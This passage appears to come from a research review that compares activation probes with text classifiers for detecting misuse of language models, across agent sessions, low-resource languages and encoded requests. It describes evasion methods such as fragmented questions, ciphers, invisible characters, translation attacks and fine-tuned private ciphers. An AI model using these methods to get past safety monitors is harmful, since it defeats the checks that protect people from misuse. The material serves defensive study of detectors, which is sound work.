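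Flash may therefore catch more attacks partly because it flags conversations as malicious more readily. The probes compare better with Pro, which flags conversations less readily. The rolling attention probe with the MultiMax rule misses 57 attacks and raises seven false alarms, while Pro misses 54 and raises eight. Reading the text doesn't guarantee fewer misses, since Flash Lite misses slightly more attacks than the selected probe.

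The probes had little chance to learn from this kind of conversation. Only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts are multi-turn attacks, because the group reduced their number to balance the mixture. It made the harmless multi-turn training conversations by joining single-turn ones, which may not teach a probe much about how a legitimate discussion develops. It also set the thresholds using short prompts. But the prompted Gemini models, which had no training on the task, also missed more multi-turn attacks than short ones, so the conversations were probably harder to judge in themselves.

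### Judging the reply with and without the conversation

Anthropic's tests with human attackers show how much a text classifier can gain from reading the prompt and reply together. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to extract answers to eight weapons questions from two systems. The older system had separate input and output classifiers, while the newer one had a single exchange classifier that read both.

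The older system used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and attackers could exploit that separation. An attacker could scatter pieces of a question across the functions in a codebase, then tell the model to reassemble the question and answer it in an altered format. The input classifier received the question only in fragments, and the output classifier received the answer without the instructions that explained its format. Cunningham and colleagues found that an exchange classifier could often detect these attacks once the model started to reply, because the reassembled text resembled ciphers that the classifier had learned to block.

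The group counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
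| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The rate of vulnerabilities per query fell by about half, but with so few vulnerabilities, this could be luck. If the 15 vulnerabilities had fallen at random across all 921,000 queries, the exchange system would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. A later system made of two exchange classifiers in a cascade had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the single exchange classifier. This is some evidence that the improvement was real, although the group had changed the questions and the payments to attackers by then.

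No probe took part in this comparison. The group used an input classifier as the exchange classifier without any special training, so the improvement appears to come from what the classifier receives. But the exchange classifier is based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the older output classifier, so a stronger model was also judging the replies. This made the exchange system use about 50% more computation. The two systems also protected different Claude models, but the group doubts that this mattered much, because in earlier tests the strength of the whole system depended largely on the strength of the classifiers.

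Having a separate model reread the whole conversation after every reply can take a lot of compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less, which Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. Like a probe, this method reuses the model's computation, but it gives its judgment as text. With Claude Fable 5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another text classifier, so they don't measure the harm that both missed.

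### A probe that carries information forward

In an agent session, the model may work through dozens of commands and files between user messages. Alfano and colleagues designed their probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, for sessions like these. At each token, the probe takes an activation of 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam and compresses it to 64 numbers with a small neural network. It uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers, and a final linear step turns the memory into a harm score. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

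The memory is a type of recurrent network called a minGRU. In its basic form, each number $h$ in the memory changes at token $t$ by the rule

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new value, and $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how far the memory moves toward it. The network computes both from the current token. The moving average that worked on long prompts has the same form, with the gate fixed at 0.5, so only 0.1% of an old score remains after ten tokens. A learned gate can stay close to zero while the agent reads a file. At 0.0001, 37% of the old value remains after 10,000 tokens. The gate can also open at an important event, such as a refusal, and let the score fall.

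The group also trained the probe on more detailed labels, one for each chunk of a session. A language model assigned them by answering a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, taking the earlier conversation into account. When an answer was uncertain, the model answered more specific questions or followed both branches. A chunk got a label only if every possible outcome agreed. This produced more than a million labeled chunks for training, about 234,000 of them harmful.

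To test whether more detailed labels helped, the group trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with a label for each chunk and the other with a single label for the whole session. They measured AUROC over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. In one pair, chunk labels raised the score for finding harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900, and for finding harmful assistance by the model from 0.614 to 0.863. But the probe with session labels was slightly better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones, at 0.958 against 0.947. The other two pairs gave similar results, so a probe can evidently learn to recognize harmful sessions without learning where the harm is.

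### Finding the harmful step and finding the harmful session

The main test has 25,004 harmful chunks in 2,828 harmful sessions. The table gives the results at the looser, 5% setting.

| Detector | Harmful chunks found | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions found | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.74% | 92.7% | 5.27% |
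| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.73% | 93.0% | 6.02% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.11% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.47% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

The Iris probe finds 93.1% of the harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, the best of the prompted text classifiers at this setting, finds 72.7%. For whole sessions, the probe finds 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 finds 92.6%, a difference small enough to be sampling error. Harmful sessions contain about nine harmful chunks on average, and Kimi K3 usually catches at least one. A company that only wants to know which sessions to review would gain little from the probe's extra accuracy at this setting, but it would gain more if it wanted to block individual steps.

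The gap is larger at the stricter 1% setting, where the Iris probe finds 80.2% of harmful sessions, GLM-5.3 Flash finds 73.3%, and Kimi K3 finds 64.9%.

The text classifiers mostly have trouble with the model's own actions. Kimi K3 finds 84.9% of harmful requests but only 67.5% of harmful assistance, while the probe finds 94.7% and 92.4%. In one example, a user describes destroying a company's billing records as routine "offboarding" work, and the model starts overwriting files. The probe flags both the request and the response. Kimi K3 scores the request 55 and the response 50, below its thresholds of 63 and 73, so it flags neither. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference, and Kimi K3 gave no explanation for its scores. Commands that overwrite files are common in legitimate work, so a classifier may give them low scores even with the conversation available.

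Memory helps, but even the probe without it finds more harmful chunks than any of the text classifiers. Its partial AUROC for chunks, which doesn't depend on one choice of threshold, is also higher, at 0.835 against 0.781 for Kimi K3. The activations for a command must therefore already carry a good deal of information about what came before. The Iris probe reaches 0.884, while the attention probe, which averages over everything so far, gets only 0.786, about the same as Kimi K3. The probes with and without recurrent memory performed about equally well when trained on 10,000 chunks, and memory helped only with more data.

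A probe can also detect a harmful session too late to stop the first harmful chunk. The Iris probe's first alert came after that chunk in 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, within it in 1,586, and before it in 279. There was no alert in the other 168. The early alerts count as detections of the session even though the flagged chunks are labeled harmless.

The probe also flags 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in sessions that are harmless throughout. Some of these flags may be correct, because when the group read some of the flagged chunks, many appeared to contain harm that the labeling model had missed. The probe's memory might also keep the score high after the harm has ended.

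### What the 20-point gap compares

The same language-model procedure labeled both the training data and the test data. The probe therefore trained on a million examples of how that procedure separates harmful from harmless, including any mistakes it makes consistently. The text classifiers were general-purpose models with no training on the labels. They were given a written policy with 42 detailed questions and made one call per chunk at a low reasoning setting, while the labeling procedure could make many calls. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can beat a single-call classifier without being better than the procedure that labeled its data.

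The 20-point gap in harmful chunks therefore reflects differences in training as well as in whether the classifier reads activations or text. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same million chunks would help separate these effects, but the study doesn't include one. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with fine-tuned text classifiers on weapons questions rather than agent sessions, and the probe nearly matched the better one. The Iris probe's advantage also depends on the kind of input, since the prompted classifiers did better on isolated requests when false positives had to be rare.

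The comparison favored the text classifiers in one way, because each received a completed chunk with its boundaries marked, while the probe had to score tokens as they arrived. In real use, a text classifier would have to wait for a step to finish or judge it before knowing where it ended.

### Longer sessions and recorded attacks

All the detectors got worse at finding harmful chunks as the amount of earlier text grew, but the Iris probe did better than the others at every length. Alfano and colleagues measured this only in their synthetic sessions, to keep the data source constant, and just 29 of those sessions had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them. The content of the chunks also changed as the earlier text got longer, so the decline may not be due to length alone.

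These sessions are a limited test of harm that builds up slowly. Among the harmful sessions from the synthetic set and from outside vendors, only 91 had more than 8,000 tokens before the first harmful chunk. Most of the others became harmful fairly early, so their later chunks test whether a detector can keep finding harm as a session continues. That is different from catching an attacker who does 50,000 tokens of legitimate work before asking for anything harmful, and the study has few such cases outside its deployment data.

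The group also tested the probe on attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 kinds of harmful behavior, adapting its approach as it went, and 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts with the probe running. It flagged 1,171 before the model began its answer and another 24 during the answer. It missed the remaining 87, or 0.56% of all attempts.

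The replay contained no harmless sessions, so it does not show how many false alarms this protection would cause. In the main test, which also included Gray Swan sessions, the probe flagged 19% of the harmless ones from Gray Swan at the same setting. That estimate has a standard error of almost nine percentage points, but it is well above the 5% target. Gray Swan also supplied some of the training data, so its attacks may have been more similar to that data than another attacker's would be.

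The remaining 87 successes covered 16 of the 88 behaviors, down from 77 without the probe. Shade made its attempts against Beam's original safeguards and received no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see which attempts the probe blocked could change the wording or the order of steps until an attempt got through.

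## Do probes hold up better than text classifiers outside English?

An attacker whose harmful request fails in English can translate it into Swahili or Amharic and try again. A probe trained on English might well catch the translation, even if its training data didn't include that language, because language models seem to represent the meaning of a sentence in similar ways across many languages, especially in their middle layers.

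A probe could also fail on requests in a language like Amharic. A model learns most of what it knows of a language during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. That text includes a lot of English but very little Amharic. If the model has learned little Amharic, its activations may not separate harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough for a probe to use.

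Both arguments also apply to text classifiers, most of which are language models with activations of their own. They can benefit from shared representations and do worse when pretraining text is scarce. In tests so far, the best detectors of both kinds lose little accuracy on translated requests in widely used languages. Both kinds fail on harder cases, and there is little evidence that probes fail less.

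### Lower scores in the right order

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied why models answer harmful requests in some languages that they refuse in others. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each made up more than 1% of the archive, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each made up less than 0.1%. Three models with seven to nine billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in the low-resource ones. In Amharic, Qwen2.5 refused only 4.4% of harmful requests.

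To find out whether the activations still distinguished these requests from harmless ones, the group built a simple linear probe. They averaged the activations $h(x)$ for harmful and for harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages, and used the difference between the averages as the weights:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

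The score $s(x)$ had an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above chance in all of them, although no data from low-resource languages was used to set the weights. The models often answered requests that a probe could have flagged.

However, harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, so a threshold set on high-resource languages could miss many of them, especially with Qwen and Llama. One or two labeled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold.

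The test cases were fairly easy because a probe could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by topic or phrasing, using little information about harm itself. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two other collections of harmful requests, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated this kind of test with harder cases. They trained linear probes for Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on English prompts alone, then applied them unchanged to nine other languages. The easy test again paired AdvBench with Alpaca. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless prompts share wording with harmful ones. A typical hard negative is a question about how to kill a computer process.

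| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
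| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The figures are AUROCs. In French and Spanish, the AUROC was almost the same on the hard cases as on the easy ones. In Telugu and Swahili it fell to about 0.8, and in Amharic nearly to chance. A developer who had run only the easy test on Qwen would have seen 0.977 for Amharic and had little reason to expect that drop.

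Easy test cases therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. An AUROC of 0.9 or more on AdvBench and Alpaca is not evidence that the probe can tell a harmful Amharic request from a harmless one with similar wording. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the probe ranks some harmless requests as more harmful than harmful ones.

Balani and Panda's experiment doesn't quite establish their further conclusion that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages. An English-trained probe can fail in Amharic because the information is missing or because it lies in a different direction than in English. A probe trained on hard cases in Amharic could help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. The harmful prompts also changed between the two tests, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. The paper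 describes the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe requests, probably by mistake, since XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

### Translation errors

Bad translation could produce the same pattern. If a translator turns a harmful request into nonsense, a low probe score is correct, but the test counts it as a miss. Bad translation probably affects hard negatives more, because many depend on a double meaning in English. A literal translation of "kill a process" might read as a threat in one language and as gibberish in another.

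Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small 600-million-parameter model, then translated them back into English and measured how closely the character sequences matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, yet on Qwen the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Poor overall translation quality is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the Telugu result. The cause is less clear for Amharic, which had the lowest score of the nine languages, at 55.5.

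The check can miss translation errors because the same model translated in both directions and could reverse its own mistakes when translating back. Comparing characters can also miss a small error that changes whether a request is harmful.

Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate for their main test, but they also tested harmful prompts that native speakers had translated or edited. Their best probes on Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on harmful prompts and accuracy on harmless ones) of 93% on MultiJail, which covers nine languages besides English, and 90% on prompts in Indonesian and related languages. The harmful prompts were evidently easy to detect even without machine translation. The harmless prompts still came from Alpaca, though, so the objection about hard negatives still applies.

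### Why the African-language results are harder to reconcile

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote second versions that fit the local culture. The group didn't measure how accurately a probe detected them. For each language, they subtracted the average activation of safe prompts from that of unsafe ones, and calculated how much of the English difference $r_{\text{en}}$ was present in the target language's difference $r_{\ell}$:

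$$R = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}}$$

In the main results for Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, $R$ was below 10% for 11 of the 12 model-language pairs and 27% for the other, Swahili in Llama. The cultural rewriting made little difference, which suggests that stilted translation was not the main cause of the weak match with English.

A low $R$ is compatible with a high AUROC. Suppose harmful prompts have an average score of 10 in English and 1 in Twi, while harmless prompts average 0 in both. The Twi gap is then 10% of the English one. If Twi scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a harmful prompt will almost always score higher than a harmless one. If the standard deviation is 5, the AUROC is only about 0.56. $R$ is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the spread.

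However, with the literal translations, half of the 12 values were negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. For Swahili in Qwen2.5, $R$ was −1%. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.991 for Swahili on the easy test with the same model family. Spread alone can't explain that difference. The groups used different prompts and layers and found their directions differently, and nobody has applied both methods to the same prompts. Easier test cases may explain part of the conflict, but it remains unresolved.

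*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of multilingual safety, reported results that fall between the two positions. Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts less well in lower-resource languages, but they could still detect harmfulness in all but the very lowest-resource ones.

### How text classifiers do by language

Text classifiers also look good on translated prompts. Two of the strongest are PolyGuard, a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which reportedly covers 119 languages. PolyGuardPrompts, a common test for them, consists of English safety data translated into other languages, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026).

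The usual measure is the F1 score, which is high only when a detector catches most harmful cases and most of its flags are correct. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), PolyGuard's per-language scores on these prompts ranged from 84 to 89, and those of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranged from 86 to 90 at its stricter setting. The results for replies are similar. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), PolyGuard scored 77.7 in English and 77.2 in Arabic, while WildGuard, another text classifier, fell from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic.

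Like probes, some text classifiers transfer through shared representations to languages outside their training data. *CREST* (2025) reports that the smaller of its two classifiers had nearly the same average F1 on its training languages and on low-resource languages it was not trained on.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, gave text classifiers a harder test in eleven languages, using cases that native-speaking experts had written or validated in each language. The harmful cases were hateful statements with no slurs, profanity or open insults. The harmless cases resembled hate speech in form, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it.

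| Language | AUROC, Qwen3Guard 8B | AUROC, PolyGuard | Missed by Qwen3Guard 8B | Missed by PolyGuard | Native annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.87 | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.82 | 9.3% | 4.3% | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.77 | 0.79 | 18.6% | 2.9% | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 63.4% | 15.9% | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 77.1% | 40.0% | 0.92 |

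The annotators' figures are balanced accuracies, which can be compared with AUROC for a yes-or-no judgment. PolyGuard achieved its low miss rates while flagging 57% to 69% of the harmless cases, depending on the language. It flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, yet it also missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

These classifiers are mainly meant to judge requests to a language model, not hate speech. The test also doesn't separate the effect of language from the difficulty of the cases written for each language. But native annotators did far better than the classifiers in Arabic and Hindi, so the cases were readable. An absence of training examples is also unlikely to explain the low scores, because PolyGuard's training data covered both languages.

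Text classifiers, like probes, varied little between languages on translated prompts but a lot on harder cases. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different material. In Arabic, the probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.961 on hard cases and PolyGuard had 0.59, but the probe judged translated requests and PolyGuard judged implicit hate written in Arabic. The Hindi results also differ in script.

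### Probes and text classifiers on the same prompts

Two studies run both kinds of detector on the same prompts. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, introduces a family of probes and compares them with other detectors. The table gives F1 for English prompts from WildGuardMix and for PolyGuardPrompts, whose originals came from that dataset.

| Detector | Reads | English prompts | Prompts in 17 languages |
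|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | Activations of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.822 | 0.360 |
| NExT-Guard | Activations of Qwen3 8B | 0.782 | 0.753 |
| PGuard with moving averages | Activations of Qwen3 8B | 0.853 | 0.835 |
| WildGuard | Text | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| PolyGuard | Text | 0.877 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Text | 0.887 | 0.865 |

SIREN, a probe, had the largest drop, but another probe lost less than 0.02. The text classifiers' losses also vary. PGuard and Qwen3Guard are the cleanest comparison because both start from Qwen3 8B, and they lost almost the same amount, 0.018 and 0.022. How developers built a detector seems to matter more here than whether it uses activations or text.

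F1 also depends on the threshold. The group calibrated PGuard's thresholds on validation data but ran SIREN at its default settings, so SIREN's large drop in F1 could come partly from a downward shift in its scores, like the one Aziz and colleagues found. The benchmark covers mostly well-resourced languages, so it is a poor guide to performance in Amharic or Twi.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) included many more low-resource languages in *OMNIGUARD*. They attached a small neural network to layer 57 of Llama 3.3 70B, the layer where activations for a sentence and its translation were most alike compared with those for unrelated sentences. They trained it on 2,800 English examples translated into about half of the test languages.

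The probe's accuracy was 88.3% in high-resource languages and 85.6% in low-resource ones. PolyGuard was more accurate in high-resource languages, at 94.5%, but fell to 79.2% in low-resource ones. This looks like strong evidence that probes hold up better than text classifiers in low-resource languages.

The test sets make this evidence much weaker. Five of the seven behind these averages appear to contain only harmful prompts, since a classifier that flagged almost nothing scored about 0% on them and about 50% on the other two, which include harmless text. If so, a detector that flagged every prompt would average about 86%, slightly more than the probe did in low-resource languages.

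On the two mixed sets, the probe was right about 76% of the time and PolyGuard about 77%, with encoded text included in both averages. PolyGuard was also slightly ahead on the mixed sets after Verma and colleagues fine-tuned it on the probe's training languages and tested both detectors on languages not included in that training. The probe's large lead on harmful prompts could therefore come partly from flagging more readily. The probe also used activations from a model ten times the size of PolyGuard.

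Both studies report each detector's results separately, so their averages don't show whether a probe and a text classifier miss the same prompts.

### How scarce pretraining text could weaken both

Suppose a model has seen the Amharic words for a poison and a medicine only a few times, and two requests that differ only in which of these words they use produce nearly the same activations. A probe on those activations can't reliably tell the requests apart, however many correctly labeled examples it trains on.

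A fine-tuned text classifier has somewhat more room to improve, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights as well as the final decision. It could learn the two words from its safety data. But the data would have to teach the language as well as the safety policy. Even 10,000 flawless Amharic examples would leave out most of the words an attacker could use, and for those the classifier would still depend on its pretraining.

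Scarce text can also lead a model to split words into more tokens. Common words in common languages often get one token each, while words in rarer languages tend to be split into several. Balani and Panda found that Qwen used 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, and 1.1 in Mandarin. Languages that needed more tokens generally had larger drops on the hard test. Token splitting can't be the whole explanation, since Hindi and Amharic both needed a little over five tokens per word, but the drop was 0.069 for Hindi and 0.416 for Amharic. Nine languages are too few to reliably separate this effect from that of scarce text in general.

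Verma and colleagues found that their probe tended to do better in languages where the underlying Llama model was better at judging whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. That task has nothing to do with safety, so the result suggests that the model's general ability in a language affects how well the probe works.

The two detectors may share the weakness because they can share a base model. PolyGuard was built from Qwen2.5 7B, the same model that both Aziz and colleagues and Balani and Panda probed. If a company protected Qwen2.5 with a probe and PolyGuard, both detectors would depend on the same pretraining. Choosing a classifier from another model family would only partly help, because every developer has access to much less Amharic text than English.

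This can make joint misses more common than the detectors' overall miss rates imply. Imagine that 90% of attacks are in English and 10% in a low-resource language. Each detector misses 5% of the English attacks and 50% of the others, and within each language their misses are independent. Each has an overall miss rate of 9.5%, so someone who assumed independence across all attacks would expect both to miss 0.9%. The actual joint miss rate is

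$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2 \approx 2.7\%$$

which is three times as high.

If a model has learned too little of a language for a probe to work, it may also be too weak in that language to help an attacker much. This may give probes an advantage over small text classifiers, which can be much worse at processing Swahili than the large model they monitor. But a model can be competent enough to help an attacker even when the English harm direction doesn't transfer to the attacker's language. Oppong and colleagues describe Mistral answering a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, although $R$ was −7% for that model and language.

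## What happens when a request is encoded, disguised or misspelt?

A request in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, poses much the same problem as a request in Amharic. A text classifier has to interpret the request itself, while a probe can use the monitored model's interpretation, which is present in the model's activations. The probe therefore has nothing to detect if the model can't interpret the request.

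The text classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught only 7% of harmful prompts in Base64. When its developers added a step that decoded the text first, it caught all 100 of them. Such a step helps only with codes that the developers thought of.

As with rare languages, a model that can't read an encoded request usually can't fulfill it. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B wrote that it had decoded a Base64 request for an attack on a database, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. Most tests would count a probe's failure to flag that request as a miss, even though the response was harmless.

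A probe that reads only the prompt can run too early to detect an encoded request. Some models may be able to decode a message only by writing it out, so its meaning first appears in the activations for the reply. An agent might also run a program to decode the message, and a probe or output classifier would then have to check the program's output.

### How often two text classifiers block encoded requests

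In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 (built on Llama 3.1 8B) and WildGuard (built on Mistral 7B), on 19 encodings. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and told the classifier which encoding each message used. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each classifier blocked.

| Change to the text | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
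|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 |
| Twelve ciphers and codes, including Base64 and Morse | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Characters in reverse order | 0 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between the letters | 83 | 71 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Accent-like marks on the letters | 79 | 25 |
| Letters replaced with invisible equivalents | 0 | 0 |

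Both classifiers catch nearly every harmful request in plain text and almost none in cipher. Most of the surface changes reduce detection less than ciphers do, but the two classifiers can give completely different results, as with full-width letters. Some of the high block rates also overstate how well a classifier detects harm, because it blocks more harmless requests too. Llama Guard 3 blocked 39 of the 100 harmless requests in look-alike letters, up from 23 in plain text.

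### Could the classifiers read what they let through?

A classifier may let an encoded request through because it failed to decode the text, or because it decoded the text and still classified the request as safe. More training on examples labelled safe or harmful could correct the second error, but would do little for a classifier that can't decode the text.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each classifier failed to decode the encoded requests or decoded them and still misclassified them. They trained a linear probe on the classifier's own activations for the plain requests, then applied it unchanged to the encoded versions. If the probe still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the classifier presumably decoded them and then misclassified any harmful ones it let through.

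A standard significance test suggested that Llama Guard 3 could read 17 of the 19 encodings and WildGuard 12, but most of these results were spurious. The harmful requests were longer, averaging 86 characters against 74, and a probe can use that difference even when the text is unreadable. It can also recognize a particular request that appeared in plain text in its training data. The group controlled for both effects and also required the probe to do clearly better than it did on encodings that the underlying model couldn't decode at all. Only three encodings passed for Llama Guard 3 and four for WildGuard. The group had to discard its most striking early result, that Llama Guard 3 seemed to read a simple cipher 77% of the time but never blocked it.

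After a further control on the block rates, only the invisible characters gave clear signs of requests that a classifier had read and let through. There were about eight such requests per 100 for Llama Guard 3 and seven for WildGuard. Even this is doubtful for WildGuard. A request counted as read if it scored above 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so a quarter of harmless requests would count too. WildGuard let 29 harmful requests through, and about seven would have counted as read even if all 29 had scored like harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 let 17 through, and about four would have counted on the same basis, so its eight is somewhat better evidence.

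The controls left no usable measurement for the ciphers, so Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that the classifiers couldn't read them. It seems likely that they couldn't, because when the group asked the underlying models to decode the messages, Llama 3.1 8B failed completely on 12 of the 19 encodings and Mistral 7B on 14.

The accuracy gap between activation probes and text classifiers should be widest when the protected model can decode far more text than the classifier can. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Fairoze and others, who built prompts that the protected model could decode but a small filter couldn't. The prompts got past 14 open text classifiers and four production systems.

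### Probes on models that have learned a cipher

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and an attacker can use this to teach the model a private cipher. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues ran an early test of detectors against such attacks. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B on seven ciphers and attached a linear probe that read one layer's activations at the last token.

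The probe flagged 96.8% to 100% of the harmful requests, depending on the cipher, and 99.5% for a family of ciphers absent from its training data. OpenAI's moderation filter, a text classifier, flagged almost none of the requests. A prompted Claude model from 2024 flagged every request in five of the ciphers, but only 80.7% and 45.8% in two that hide the message in ordinary-looking verse. It was instructed to reject encrypted messages, which it could do without decoding them.

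However, all the ciphered test requests were harmful, so the probe could have done just as well by learning to recognize ciphered text, whatever it meant. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how a test without harmless requests can mislead. They measured how often models themselves refuse requests written in look-alike letters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have made the two models look nearly the same.

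Later work suggests that a probe trained on plain text can detect harm in an encoded request if the model can decode it. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on plain text and tested it on five ciphers. The same probe's AUROC was about 0.6 before the model had learned the ciphers and as high as 0.989 afterwards, compared with 0.999 on plain text. The ciphers were the same both times, so the appearance of the text can't explain the improvement. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) likewise found that probes trained on plain text detected the harm when the model could decode the input, but did no better than chance when it couldn't.

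Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and that adding just one family of ciphers to its training data helped a great deal. The probe that He and colleagues later built needed no ciphers in training. The results may differ partly because Youstra and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, while He and colleagues reported AUROC. The later probe also combined evidence from many tokens and all layers. Neither study tested its probe against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it.

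### Known jailbreaks and narrative disguises

An attacker can also keep a request in readable English but change how it is presented. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on known jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix, and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The probes' training data contained neither kind.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Narrative disguises missed | Short hard negatives flagged |
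|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Rolling attention, tested with MultiMax | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| AlphaEvolve's early design | 9.28% | 42.28% | 28.07% | 8.05% |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 16.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
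| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |

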